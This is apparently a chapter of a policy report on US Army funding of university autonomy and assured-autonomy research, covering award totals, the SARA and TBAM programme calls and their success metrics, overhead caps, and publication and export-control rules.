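In 2021 the University of Maryland signed a five-year cooperative agreement with ARL on AI and Autonomy for Multi-Agent Systems (ArtIAMAS). The university's *UMD, UMBC, ARL Announce $68M Cooperative Agreement to Accelerate AI, Autonomy* describes the agreement as worth "up to $68 million". That sum was a ceiling, which the agency has no duty to reach. Under such an agreement, the agency commits money in instalments, called obligations, as the work proceeds and Congress provides funds.

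The second instalment was $10,375,000, according to the University of Maryland's *ArtIAMAS cooperative agreement receives $10.3M in second-year funding*. In January 2023 the university's *ArtIAMAS Receives Third-Year Funding of Up to $15.1M* (2023) gave a running total of $26.5 million, which leaves only about $1 million for the first year. Had ARL spread the $68 million ceiling evenly over five years, the total after three instalments would have been $40.8 million. To reach the ceiling, ARL would have had to commit nearly $21 million in each of the last two years, well above any earlier instalment. The $26.5 million may also be too high, because it includes the full "up to" $15.1 million for the third year. In the second year the university expected funding to reach $68 million, but in the third it said only that funding might.

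Partners' announcements can make the total look even larger. UMBC's *AI and Autonomy for Multi-Agent Systems (ArtIAMAS)* describes a $20 million subcontract to the university's Baltimore County campus, which is part of the $68 million. Adding the two campuses' figures therefore counts the $20 million twice.

Karl Kappra, then head of ARL's Futures Division, traced the agreement partly to a white paper that Maryland researchers had sent in response to an open funding call, according to Defense One's *US Army, UMD Form AI Partnership* (2021). He said they had based it on their knowledge of the Army's need for autonomous systems. After more than 25 years of joint work, they knew that need well. The professors may have been pursuing their own interests or anticipating the Army's, and after so long a partnership even they may find it hard to tell which.

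The term ended in 2026. The Center for Real-time Distributed Sensing and Autonomy, a partner in the project, gives its funding dates as 2021 to 2026. The last event listed in the University of Maryland's *ArtIAMAS Events* is a field experiment at an ARL test site on 7 August 2025. Neither the university nor the laboratory appears to have published a final total or announced an extension.

The Army has continued to fund Maryland through other awards. In July 2025 it awarded the university a contract for a testbed on "human-agent system-intelligence", worth up to $6.4 million if it runs until 2030. These figures come from HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award data. The subject overlaps with ArtIAMAS's work on teams of people and machines, but nothing in the award record links the two. The contract is also far too small to replace the agreement, and the Army initially committed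 only about $1 million of the possible $6.4 million.

A larger agreement with ARL, called DataDRIVER, began in 2023 and runs to February 2028. Bender announced it in *Army Research Lab Award to Focus on Advanced AI, Machine Learning* as a $78.2 million award for data-driven engineering, including projects to develop an electronic nose for hazardous materials and a way to identify mobile phones by their radio signals. By February 2025, two years into the term, ARL had committed $48.8 million, according to HigherGov. That is 62 per cent of the announced sum, compared with 39 per cent for ArtIAMAS after its third instalment. Evidently, no standard discount can convert an announced figure into actual funding.

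### The Carnegie Mellon agreements

Carnegie Mellon University (2019) announced a cooperative agreement with ARL "totaling $72 million over 5 years" for a consortium of universities it led. This sum may also have been a ceiling, like Maryland's "up to" figure, although the wording sounds firmer. No public record of the final amount has emerged. The announced annual amounts were nearly the same, at $14.4 million for Carnegie Mellon's group and $13.6 million for Maryland's.

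Carnegie Mellon and ARL had started working together in 2018 under the laboratory's Open Campus initiative, according to the U.S. Army's *Battlefield artificial intelligence gets $72M Army investment*. Like Maryland's researchers, Carnegie Mellon's already knew the laboratory before the large award. Much of the planned research concerned AI that processes intelligence and supports decisions, and some concerned robots that work with people.

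Other Army awards to Carnegie Mellon are easy to confuse with this one. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps Carnegie Mellon for Potential $70M AI R&D Contract* reported a separate $70 million contract for an AI development framework. That contract had a single bidder and was due to end in April 2025. In 2020, ARL also gave the university a contract under which ARL issues individual orders for research. The orders could total $30.5 million, of which ARL had committed $21.0 million, according to HigherGov.

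End dates can also change. According to HigherGov, the Army moved the end of a smaller 2023 cooperative agreement from July 2028 to September 2026, even though its commitments under the agreement had grown from $520,833 to $3.7 million. The summary does not state the subject of the work or the reason for the change.

| Award | Announced or potential sum | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland, ArtIAMAS (2021–2026) | $68 million | $26.5 million by the third year |
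| Maryland, DataDRIVER (2023–2028) | $78.2 million | $48.8 million by February 2025 |
| Carnegie Mellon, consortium agreement (2019, five years) | $72 million | Unclear |
| Carnegie Mellon, research orders (2020, five years) | $30.5 million | $21.0 million |

Initial award records, by contrast, can understate funding. In December 2019 DARPA gave Maryland $186,000 for research on making AI harder to fool, with an end date a year later. DARPA kept extending the work until May 2024, by which time it had committed $3.08 million, according to HigherGov. The initial award was about 6 per cent of that total.

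### Why there is no total for assured autonomy

The defence budget has no line named for assured autonomy, so an analyst would have to calculate the total from individual awards. This would mean multiplying the amount spent on each award by the share that went to assurance, then adding the results. Public records give the amounts imperfectly, as the Maryland and Carnegie Mellon cases show, and hardly ever give the shares.

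The estimate for ArtIAMAS depends heavily on how much of its work is counted as assured autonomy. The University of Maryland's *AI and Autonomy for Multi-Agent Systems* lists seven research areas. One covers models, tools and processes for design, test and verification. The others include navigation, human-machine teaming and machine learning for energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants. If all seven areas had equal budgets, verification would have received about $3.8 million of the first $26.5 million. But the university also says that the whole agreement is meant to produce "safe, effective, and resilient" technology, and an analyst who took that literally could count everything. Counting everything up to the agreement's ceiling would give $68 million, about eighteen times the lowest estimate.

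Both extremes are probably wrong. Work on navigation may include a method for keeping a robot away from people, while part of the verification budget may pay for simulators that help developers test speed as much as safety. An analyst could divide the funding more accurately by reading project descriptions and interviewing the researchers, but two careful analysts might still divide the same project differently. Any precise total for the field should therefore include a list of the awards counted and the rule used to split them.

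Because the total is missing, budgets are of limited use in settling whether military money redirected research or added to it. They do show that the Army has recently had less money for basic research, and that large agreements support many people at once. ArtIAMAS funded more than 50 faculty members and 120 students in its third year. Like the archives, budgets cannot show what those people would have done without the money.

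The University of Maryland as a whole depended much less on the ArtIAMAS agreement than some of its engineers may have, especially those in any robotics laboratory that relied on it for student stipends. The university's *Enterprise 2024* (2024) reports a record $834 million in research funding. The third instalment of ArtIAMAS was less than 2 per cent of that, but it was one of the largest single-year research awards in the history of the engineering school.

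### The dispute over overhead

Part of most research awards pays for overhead (indirect costs), such as buildings, electricity, accounting and the staff who handle safety and export rules. Each university negotiates an overhead rate with the government and charges that percentage on most of a project's direct costs, such as salaries and materials. The University of Maryland's published agreement (2024) sets separate rates for work on and off its premises. If a project includes both, the off-site rate applies to the off-site work only if that work lasts at least three consecutive months. ArtIAMAS's field experiments on Army land took a day or two, so they would not have qualified for the off-site rate.

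A MURI award of $1.5 million a year pays for $1 million of direct research and $500,000 of overhead if, for simplicity, the universities charge overhead at 50 per cent of all direct costs. If the government capped the rate at 15 per cent and left the award unchanged, direct research would rise to about $1.3 million. If it instead kept direct research at $1 million, the award would shrink to $1.15 million and the universities would have to find the other $350,000 of overhead elsewhere.

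Supporters of a cap usually expect the first outcome, and universities the second. The universities' case is stronger where the costs are real and hard to reduce. Research on flying robots, for example, needs a netted hall and someone to check export rules, whatever rate the government pays. Supporters can reply that an institution with a high rate has little reason to hold down administrative costs. Much depends on whether an agency would put the savings back into research, which a cap alone does not require.

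Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a 15 per cent cap on overhead in defence awards to universities in May 2025. Universities and their associations sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the policy that summer. The administration has pursued the same cap at the National Institutes of Health, and its 2027 budget request seeks it again despite court injunctions and prohibitions by Congress, according to Harvard University. If a cap on defence awards took effect, universities would probably have the most reason to turn down work that needs expensive test facilities, unless the Army supplied the site, as it did for ArtIAMAS.

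## How Army programme documents turn military needs into research tasks

Funding calls give a better idea than budgets of what the Army wanted university researchers to do, because in them an agency describes a military problem, the conditions a solution must cope with and the measures of success. The calls for one ARL programme, Scalable, Adaptive and Resilient Autonomy (SARA), are detailed enough to trace a single military need through to the score used to judge solutions. They are good evidence of what ARL intended when it wrote them, but much weaker evidence of what the researchers then did.

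### One cycle of SARA

ARL started SARA in 2020 as a collaborative research alliance. The first year's $2.9 million went to six universities, a research institute in Florida and GE Research, according to ARL's *Army awards nearly $3M to push research boundaries in off-road autonomy* (2020). That is an average of about $360,000 each. SARA built on two long-running robotics alliances, but ARL organised it in one-year "sprints" so that it could change the topic as the technology and its objectives changed.

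The fullest description of the procedure is in the Army Research Laboratory's *Scalable Adaptive Resilient Autonomy (SARA)* (2024), the call for the fourth cycle.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | ARL adds a new problem to the standing call | ARL |
| Proposal | Applicants pick a sub-topic and a method, and may suggest measures | Applicants, within ARL's topic |
| Screening | ARL staff check merit, usefulness to the Army and available money | ARL staff |
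| Selection | Government and outside experts rate the proposals | A government official, on the panel's advice |
| Trial year | Recipients meet ARL researchers every two weeks and add code to ARL's software | Both, though ARL controls the software and robots |
| Field tests | Both sides run the code on ARL's robots in Maryland and record the results | Both, subject to ARL's staff and site being free |
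| Extension | ARL funds up to three more years, at most one year at a time | The government |

The Army Research Laboratory (ARL) chose each SARA cycle's topic by looking at the programme's results so far and at advances elsewhere in the field. ARL's *Army program introduces new software for robot autonomy* (2021) gives a shift in the Army's priorities as another possible reason for a change of course. The first cycle dealt with fast off-road planning, the second with dense vegetation and forest, the third with long distances, and the fourth with robots that lose communications or have to cross several kinds of terrain.

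Applicants to the fourth cycle had 36 days to apply. They could write up to ten pages on the trial year and four on a possible extension, including the hypotheses they would test. They could depart from some of the Army Research Laboratory's (ARL's) assumptions if they explained what difference that would make. ARL expected to spend $2.5 million on the whole cycle, less than a fifth of what the Maryland agreement could have paid in an average year.

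The panel judged scientific merit and relevance, plans for collaboration, and the team's experience. It also considered cost, without assigning it a weight. The call was for research on driving through forests, but according to its text the panel would assess merit against the state of the art in "cybersecurity techniques for military tactical systems". ARL had presumably copied the passage from another call. The error is harmless, but it is a reason not to read too much into a single phrase in one of these documents. Rejected applicants received no feedback, so they had little besides these documents from which to learn what ARL preferred.

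ARL exerted the most control over the work by requiring recipients to put their code into ARL's own autonomy software. Brett Piekarski, then chief scientist of ARL's computing directorate, said in 2021 that code written for a university's own robots would not transfer easily to Army vehicles. He told the Army Research Laboratory that the SARA model let it "drive the performers to integrate their solutions into a government-owned software stack".

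The software for ground robots has four main parts. The first turns camera and laser data into labelled objects, and the second builds a map while locating the robot on it. The third plans a path to a given point, and the fourth plans in terms of objects and tasks, such as going to a particular building. Two weeks after the first meeting, each recipient had to submit a slide showing where in this software it would replace, modify or add something. ARL wanted experiments to show that a replacement or modification improved performance, or that an addition gave the robot a new capability.

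The arrangement gave recipients access to ARL's simulator, its robots and about 500 acres of woods, fields and mock town at Graces Quarters, part of Aberdeen Proving Ground. A small university group could hardly have built such a test site itself. Recipients could also keep developing on their own machines between visits, and ARL took only a non-exclusive licence to their software. But fitting their algorithms to ARL's software left them less time to work on other versions of the problem.

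At the end of the trial year, the government alone decided whether to extend an award. It considered the results, the relevance to Army manoeuvre, the likely contribution to ARL's code and the money available, and it could renegotiate the technical focus at the same time. There is no public record of what was said at the fortnightly meetings, but an extension could make a project four times as long, which gave recipients a strong reason to satisfy ARL's engineers.

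### From lost radio contact to a score

When SARA began, its manager, Eric Spero, told the Army Research Laboratory (ARL) that robots must be able to enter an unfamiliar area without maps or communications and then perform "safely and effectively at the Army's operational tempo". Four years later, ARL turned the need to operate without communications into a research task.

The 2024 call starts from the assumption that robots cannot rely on outside data to finish a task, and that satellite navigation is absent or intermittent. They must travel distances on the order of kilometres, mostly through forest. In ARL's example, a team of robots has its orders and is on its way to an objective when contact drops out. The Army Research Laboratory asked for algorithms that let at least two machines keep mapping, replanning and working together until they complete the objective "without human intervention".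 It suggested measuring success by:

- the success rate, time taken and area covered, each compared with the same mission under normal communications
- the percentage of the mission completed, with reasons for any shortfall
- the number of human interventions, with reasons for each

Comparing results on the same mission with and without communications is sensible because it separates the effect of losing contact from the difficulty of the forest. Dividing the success rate without communications by the rate with them gives about 0.67 for a team that completes 12 of 20 missions without radios and 18 of 20 with them. But a poor team can still score well, since one that completes 6 of 20 either way gets a perfect 1. ARL would also need the absolute completion rate, which its second measure supplies.

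When ARL turned the need into these measures, it excluded radios and waveforms, although a better radio is an obvious answer to lost contact. Other parts of the Army may well have been working on radios, but within SARA, ARL treated the communications problem as one of autonomy.

ARL also counted it as a success when a robot carried on after losing contact. The robot could instead stop or return to the last place where it had a signal. Stopping is often the safest choice near people, though perhaps not under fire, but it would score badly on measures of completion, time and area.

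ARL was aware of the difficulty, as its guiding questions include whether robots should continue on their last command and which command takes precedence if only one robot receives an update. Suppose an operator cancels a mission because hikers have wandered into the area, and the message reaches only one of three robots. The most important thing to know about the system is then whether the other two stop, but none of the suggested measures would record this. If those two continued to the objective, they might be credited with completing the mission.

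ARL's drone software includes a failsafe for losing the pilot's radio-control link, geographic limits on flight, and options to land, return home or switch off the motors. The pilot's link may be separate from the one that carries mission orders, so a drone with this failsafe could still continue its mission after losing contact with commanders. ARL gave recipients these protections as existing features and did not propose to score anyone on improving them.

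### Measures of safety and of independence

ARL also suggested five measures for the performance of the whole robot, whichever sub-topic a team chose.

| Measure | What it mainly shows | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Number and duration of human interactions | Independence from operators | Indirect, since some interactions prevent accidents |
| Mean distance between interactions | Independence from operators | Indirect |
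| Mean time between interactions | Independence from operators | Indirect |
| Speed compared with one remotely driven ground robot | Speed | None by itself, and higher speed can add risk |
| Complexity of the terrain crossed | Difficulty of the test | Shows where the other results apply |

Three of the five metrics measure independence, and none measures safety directly. The number of interactions falls when a robot gets better at avoiding danger, but also when it gets worse at noticing danger. ARL could reasonably reply that people usually step in when something is going wrong, so a robot that rarely needs help is probably driving well.

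Suppose a robot crosses 12 kilometres and calls its operator for help four times, an average of 3 kilometres between interactions. It also passes twice within centimetres of a steep drop that it failed to detect. Its designers then add a runtime monitor, which stops the robot and calls the operator whenever the ground ahead looks doubtful. On the same route, the monitor stops the robot at both drops and raises two false alarms, bringing the total to eight interactions. The robot is safer, but the journey takes longer and its score, the average distance between interactions, falls to 1.5 kilometres. The near misses did not count against the original version, although a crash would have, because somebody would have had to fetch the robot.

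The other sub-topic of the fourth cycle concerned four-legged robots that switch between terrains such as mud, rubble and tall grass. Its measures include failure rate, distance from the intended path and the percentage of successful switches between terrains. These are closer to assurance because they record errors whether or not a person intervened, but they cover only how well the robot moves and do not include harm to anyone nearby.

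ARL did address safety, requiring the hardware, software and pilot of any drone flown at its site to meet its requirements and certifications. Staff enforced safety as a condition of using the site, but researchers did not compete to improve it. The programme's general aims also included better methods and measures for testing intelligent systems, although neither sub-topic of the fourth cycle took this up.

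SARA also funded work closer to assurance than a reader would expect from the 2024 measures. The Army Research Laboratory's account of the first year describes a planner that allows for mistakes in classifying the ground, and perception models that work better where training data are scarce. Both could support claims in an assurance case. The difference between the measures and the funded work is a good reason to check calls against results.

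### Basic research and the cycles that followed

The fourth cycle excluded "basic and foundational research". A general theorem about which states a robot can reach after losing contact would not have qualified unless the applicants had tied it to software they could test within a year.

Other passages and documents are less strict. Elsewhere in the same call, ARL required research to fit the defence budget's definitions of basic or applied research. An official list of alliances, *Collaborative Research Alliance (CRA)*, puts SARA and the other alliances under basic research only. Five months before the fourth call, the Army Research Office's *DEVCOM ARL HBCU/MI Research Partnerships* (2023) had offered historically Black and other minority-serving institutions money for basic research attached to SARA or one of six other programmes. The exclusion therefore did not close the alliance to basic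 research altogether. It is still the best guide to what ARL wanted from its own competition, because it was written for that cycle, while the budget definitions are standard text.

ARL planned five more cycles, the last starting in fiscal 2029. Applicants already had reason to be cautious about this schedule, because ARL had made no new awards or extensions in fiscal 2022 and had issued the third call in March 2023, two years after the second. GrantExec's *Scalable, Adaptive, and Resilient Autonomy (SARA)*, a commercial copy of the posting history from April 2025, shows nothing later than the fourth cycle. ARL does not appear to have published a fifth call since.

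The alliance appears to be still open, since *Collaborative Research Alliance (CRA)* listed it separately from completed alliances in June 2026. It could be open even if there has been no new competition, because awards from the fourth cycle were due to start in November 2024 and would last until late 2028 with all their extensions. ARL may have postponed or dropped the later cycles, and no public explanation has emerged.

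### Tactical behaviours

ARL modelled a second programme, Tactical Behaviors for Autonomous Maneuver (TBAM), on SARA. TBAM deals with teams of robots facing an enemy. The Army Research Laboratory's *Tactical Behaviors for Autonomous Maneuver Collaborative Research Program* (2024) offered two-year trial awards, which could be extended by up to two years. ARL planned a new topic every two years from fiscal 2022 to 2030, each to support an ARL scientist's research. Recipients had to demonstrate their methods in simulation, and ARL might then adapt the results for real robots.

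In the 2024 scenario, "Preparation for Contact", a team of robots moving through hostile territory detects an unknown group that may or may not have noticed them. The robots have a short time to gain an advantage, perhaps by taking cover or learning more about the group. Looking is risky because a robot that peers over a ridge to count the enemy also exposes itself. The researchers therefore have to find a plan that balances how much the robots learn against how much they reveal.

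ARL proposed to measure how often or how long the enemy could see the robots, how fast the robots completed the manoeuvre compared with a manned or remotely driven system, and how many robots the team could lose with less than x per cent disruption to its performance. ARL did not give a value for x. It would also consider the difficulty and variety of the scenarios.

The scenario opens with an unidentified group, and ARL mentioned that the group's intent might be ambiguous. Yet the listed measures do not include how often the robots mistake bystanders for an enemy. As in SARA, the measures are examples and applicants could have proposed others, but the list still shows which errors ARL thought of first.

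ARL justified the programme partly by saying that the commercial sector does not usually work on these problems. This is plausible for robots that hide from an enemy, and it supports the view that military money adds research nobody else would pay for. But the money may also have redirected research, because the professors who took up the problem would presumably have worked on something else.

### Three other routes into Army research

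A professor who wants to prove a general result about learned controllers would do better with an ARO grant. The Army Research Laboratory's *Broad Agency Announcement for Foundational Research* (2022) accepts proposals at any time until November 2027. It refers applicants to a website of topics that are "suggestive, rather than limiting", and one heading is for ideas that fit none of the others. ARO's most common award pays for one investigator, plus one or two students or a postdoctoral researcher, for three years. ARO looks for research with uses 20 to 30 years away, and its grants come with no fortnightly meetings or compulsory software.

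ARO influences this research mostly before applicants submit a proposal. It strongly encourages them to discuss the idea with the scientist in charge of the topic, who then reads the optional white paper, if there is one, and recommends whether to go further. A professor might drop one idea and develop another after a telephone call, and the written record would contain only the proposal that matched ARO's interests. ARL can also change the topics on the website without amending the call, though it keeps a daily copy.

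The alliance on Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology (DCIST) began with a much broader problem. Intelligence Community News' *ARL posts vision for Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology* reproduces the 2017 notice, in which ARL imagined soldiers in 2040 and beyond working with anything from tens of machines to swarms, spread over large areas in contested territory. Some parts of the system would make decisions faster than people can.

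ARL presented these points as "basic assumptions", but they restrict how the machines' decisions can be checked for safety. If machines decide faster than a person can follow, the person cannot check each decision, so any check has to be automatic or done in advance. ARL had earlier wanted its robots to act independently "within well prescribed bounds", according to the same notice. The list of assumptions gives no further detail about those bounds. Researchers could take that as an invitation to work on them or as a sign that ARL was focused on other problems.

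Academics lead such alliances and should have more freedom to divide a vision like this into projects than a SARA team with a one-year award. DCIST was still listed as a current alliance in June 2026.

AI2C, the Army's AI centre in Pittsburgh, leaves applicants the most to work out. It asks for measures of "ethical compliance" and methods of evaluating complex AI systems, but gives no scenario, test site or definition of success. Applicants would have to decide what compliance means, how to observe it and what score is good enough. In SARA, ARL had turned the need into measures before anyone applied, so applicants to AI2C would have far more influence if the centre funds their work.

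Applicants get few clues about whether a topic will be funded. They may submit a white paper of up to three pages, and Army Futures Command states that the centre will reply only if it wants a full proposal. The command also promises to post separate topics with "strong potential for funding", which implies that topics on the standing list, including the measures of ethical compliance, have less.

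In the AI2C call, Army Futures Command explains that it mostly pays researchers' actual costs instead of a fixed price, partly because this allows "some flexibility in the redirection of efforts". The reasons it gives for changing direction are new experimental results and changes in Army guidance. Any sensible funder would respond to new results, but changes in guidance are closer to the redirection that critics of military funding have in mind. The passage does not show how often the centre has used this flexibility.

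### How academics influence the agenda

Academics can influence what the Army asks for in several ways. The most direct is to propose research before a suitable topic exists, as Maryland's researchers did with the white paper that helped lead to their agreement. Academics can also use ARO's small awards for short, exploratory projects. The Army Research Laboratory claims that these awards have helped to shape new directions in Army research, though it gives no examples. ARO also pays for conferences and workshops, where academics can raise problems with programme managers, but showing that a particular topic began at one of these events would require minutes or interviews.

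In its 2024 call for research on tactical behaviours, the Army Research Laboratory (ARL) cited papers from the programme's first cycle and invited applicants to build on them. The papers covered topics such as moving in formation around obstacles and using game theory to hide a mission's purpose from an observer. Academics who had solved part of the first cycle's problems thus helped define the problems in the 2024 call, within a field ARL had chosen.

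SARA let applicants propose additional or alternative measures if they were "relevant and observable" and the applicants justified them. Academics could have used this rule to propose measures of safety, such as the number of near misses or the time that robots take to respond when an order is cancelled. This would have taken up some of a team's ten pages, with no assurance that the reviewers would care. Applicants had less scope to influence the requirements at the online briefings, since ARL warned that its answers to questions would not change them.

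The Army Research Laboratory (ARL) also influences academic research, and has been open about doing so. Its *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026) describes how ARL scientists approached Byron Boots at a conference in 2018. Boots was using machine learning to drive small radio-controlled cars, and they invited him to apply the work to military ground vehicles. They gave him and his students data and experiments from terrain that mattered to the Army. Boots later praised ARL for introducing difficult off-road problems and funding basic exploratory research on them.

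This is among the clearest cases of redirection in the public record, but the change was mild. Boots kept his methods and, apparently with enthusiasm, applied them to different vehicles and terrain. The account comes from ARL's public affairs office, which had good reason to choose a favourable example. According to the article, ARL also hopes to turn more leading academics into "mission-informed innovators", so it at least intends to affect what they work on.

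### Priorities in 2026

Kimberly Ploskonka, acting director of the Army Research Laboratory (ARL) since June 2026, wants its research to support the Army's current reorganisation and to move faster with less bureaucracy, according to the laboratory's announcement. She told staff, "Our mission is not simply to conduct research", but to give soldiers and commanders an advantage. The announcement names biology, materials, photonics, electronics, quantum science, energy and weapons among the laboratory's scientific areas, but does not mention autonomy.

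The omission probably means little. None of ARL's eleven competencies was named autonomy either, and ARL has continued to work on it. On 27 August 2026 it held an Autonomy and Robotics Day at Graces Quarters, where its researchers and partners from universities, companies and government showed their work. *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* (Vance, 2026) lists the themes as teaming between soldiers and robots, awareness of surroundings, and swarms "for increased lethality and survivability". ARL also has a division with autonomy in its name and is running joint experiments with Singapore on robots for disaster relief, according to the U.S. Army's *DEVCOM hosts Singapore Army general, promotes international research collaboration*.

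Autonomy is a priority for the whole Army. In October its top officer, General LaNeve, announced that the command above ARL was adding autonomous systems to its name, as Sampson reported in *LaNeve to industry* (2026). The laboratory therefore seems unlikely to move away from the subject now.

Assurance does not appear among Ploskonka's reported priorities or the themes of the August event. A laboratory under pressure to move faster might treat it as an obstacle or as an urgent need. Ploskonka has promised a new strategy for ARL that draws on the views of its staff and partners. She does not appear to have published it yet, so university researchers may still be able to argue for including assurance.

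## Rules on publication, secrecy and foreign ties

A university group can usually publish a safety flaw it finds in work funded by a basic research grant. If it finds the same flaw while testing Army software under contract, it may need an official's permission to publish, and some of its students may not be allowed to see the data.

### The policy of 1985

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology through American universities. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences, which concluded in 1982 that a good deal of technology had leaked, but that universities and open scientific communication were minor sources.

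President Reagan's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, still governs when the government may restrict research results. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. These results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency has to classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before making the award.

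The directive lets agencies either classify research or leave it unrestricted, with little in between. Classified research needs cleared staff and guarded rooms, so an agency has good reason not to classify a student's project as a precaution. A Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, welcomed the policy on behalf of scientists who had fought hard for it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was more wary and found a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive also explicitly allows restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export control laws.

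The Defense Department has reaffirmed the policy more than once. In 2008 John Young, the under secretary for acquisition, told the services not to put security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research. He was responding to concern about new restrictions imposed after the attacks of September 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. His successor, Ashton Carter, issued nearly identical guidance in 2010. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) could not tell why he thought it necessary. Perhaps some contracting officers were still adding restrictions.

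Young's memorandum, which the Association of American Universities posted on its website, classifies all basic research (6.1) as fundamental, along with applied research (6.2) that a university carries out on campus. Applied research loses this status in rare cases where it is likely to reveal manufacturing methods critical to defence or the performance of military systems. The award then records the restrictions.

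### Three ways around the policy

Export controls restrict the transfer of certain equipment, software and technical data to other countries. They also cover transfers inside the United States. If a professor shows controlled data to a foreign student, the law may treat this as an export to the student's country.

Fundamental research is largely exempt. In *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), COGR, an association of research universities, interpreted the exemption as covering who may join a project as well as who may read the results. The exemption does not cover work done under limits on publication or access, or controlled equipment or software that a sponsor lends to a research group. A foreign student might therefore be allowed to read a group's paper but not the manual for the Army sensor the group used.

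Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material that agencies must protect under law or government-wide policy. It can include technical data about military vehicles. Holders must keep it on approved computer systems and share it only for a lawful government purpose. This looks like the middle category that Reagan's directive was meant to rule out. The department avoids a contradiction by not counting research that involves such information as fundamental research. An agency can therefore take a project out of the open category by giving researchers protected data, without classifying anything.

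The terms of an applied research contract can also limit publication. Under a standard defence clause, a contractor needs written approval to release unclassified information about the work, unless it is already public or the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. But the Army Research Laboratory required publicly releasable reports in SARA's fourth cycle, which was for applied research, though it left the terms for algorithms and data to be set award by award.

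### One flaw under two awards

Suppose a university group tests the perception software of a driverless truck. The software labels each patch of ground as safe or unsafe, and the group finds that it labels wet plastic sheeting as firm road. The truck would drive into a ditch covered with it. This matters to the Army because an enemy could dig such a ditch, and to makers of farm vehicles because farmers cover a lot of ground with plastic.

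With a 6.1 grant, the group might train its own network on public images and test it on a small vehicle it built. A student from any country could normally do the work. The group could publish the paper, the images and the code without asking the Army, and everyone, including foreign armies, could see them on the same day.

Under a restricted contract, the Army might lend the group the software from one of its trucks, along with protected data about the camera. The group would send the contracting officer a report marked with a statement of who may receive it. One common statement limits distribution to the Defense Department and its American contractors.

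| Possible reader | Under the 6.1 grant | Under the restricted contract |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign student in the group | Yes | Only with authorisation |
| Army office responsible for the truck | Yes | Yes |
| Maker of the truck, an American defence contractor | Yes | Yes, for its defence work |
| Maker of farm vehicles with no defence contracts | Yes | No |
| Researchers at other universities | Yes | Only if they are eligible defence contractors |
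| Foreign army | Yes | No |

Secrecy is easiest to justify while the trucks are in use and the Army has not yet fixed their software, because it protects soldiers from an attack that an enemy can carry out with a roll of plastic. Once the Army fixes the software, most of that reason disappears, but the restriction may remain. Meanwhile, the farm-vehicle company might be training its software on similar images and repeating the mistake.

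The group could ask permission to publish a general version that says networks trained on certain images confuse shiny surfaces with roads, but leaves out the Army truck. This would help the farm-vehicle company, but a competent enemy could probably guess what was left out. Delaying publication for a few months while the Army repairs its trucks might be a better compromise.

These restrictions can also distort the public record. For example, if researchers found a flaw in two of six campus vehicles and three of four Army trucks, half of the vehicles tested would have it. But if only the campus results were public, outsiders would put the rate at one in three. With other numbers, they might overestimate the rate instead.

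### Open campuses and restricted laboratories

Universities can accept both kinds of award by doing the work in different places. Carnegie Mellon University (1988) bars academic departments from restricted research, which it defines as all classified work and any other work that requires a publication delay of more than six months. The policy assigns such research to "semi-autonomous units" and names two, the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute, which the Defense Department sponsors.

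A company that funds work in a department may ask for up to six months to secure patents and 30 days to remove its own confidential information from a paper. If a student needs the results for academic credit, the policy allows only the 30-day delay. The policy has no explicit rule for contracts that let an official withhold approval indefinitely, but such a contract would presumably count as restricted, since the delay could easily exceed six months.

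A Carnegie Mellon professor who wanted to test the Army's truck would therefore have to work as a consultant to a semi-autonomous unit or take leave from her department. The university would ignore the work in promotion decisions until it was released. A student could occasionally take a job on the project, but would be told in writing that the work could not count towards a degree. These rules protect students from spending years on a thesis they cannot submit. They also give young academics a strong reason to choose the small campus vehicle over the Army's truck, although a flaw in the truck may matter more.

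Under the policy, the university keeps some oversight of the semi-autonomous units. It expects classified projects to remain a small fraction of any unit's research. A faculty-level research council reviews all restricted contracts each year, including their sponsors and amounts, and reports to the faculty and student senates on their overall effect. Its reports would be a good starting point for estimating how much restricted safety research the university does.

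Johns Hopkins University has a much larger separate laboratory, the Applied Physics Laboratory. The Navy sponsors the laboratory, which does both classified and unclassified work and has about 8,800 staff and a budget of $2.09 billion, according to Wikipedia's *Applied Physics Laboratory*. Its weapons work has drawn opposition on campus. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2019) quoted a critic who urged students to speak out against the laboratory's contract with the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center.

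In 2020 the university committed $30 million of its own money to the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, which the laboratory and the university's engineering school run together. *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021) describes the institute's first ten projects, each of which had at least one leader from the laboratory and one from the engineering school.

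One project dealt with physical attacks on visual recognition, in which someone sticks a patch on an object or covers part of it. Another, called RADICS, combined monitors with learned controllers to keep city-scale infrastructure safe. A third tested successive software versions to check that updates had not introduced new failures. The institute planned demonstrations in autonomous vehicles, safe cities and health care.

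Because the university paid for these projects itself, no defence sponsor could use the terms of an award to hold back a paper. Laboratory staff would still have had to leave out restricted information they knew from other work. But someone who has seen how military perception systems fail can suggest a useful problem without revealing where the idea came from, and a colleague on campus can study it with public data.

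The institute is also modest evidence that universities would study assurance without military grants. Johns Hopkins chose to fund work on verification, runtime monitors and protection against attacks, all of which defence agencies fund elsewhere. However, nine of the project leaders worked for a laboratory that depends on defence work, and the institute hoped to find government partners. The university may have been investing in research that it expected defence agencies to fund later.

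### Foreign partners and the 2026 audits

NSDD-189 mostly concerns who may see research results, but since 2019 Congress and the Defense Department have added rules about who may take part in the research. Section 1286 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019 led to a list of foreign institutions that the department considers a risk to American research. The act for fiscal 2025 barred defence money for fundamental research done with listed institutions, and the act for fiscal 2026 extended the restrictions, according to the Association of American Universities.

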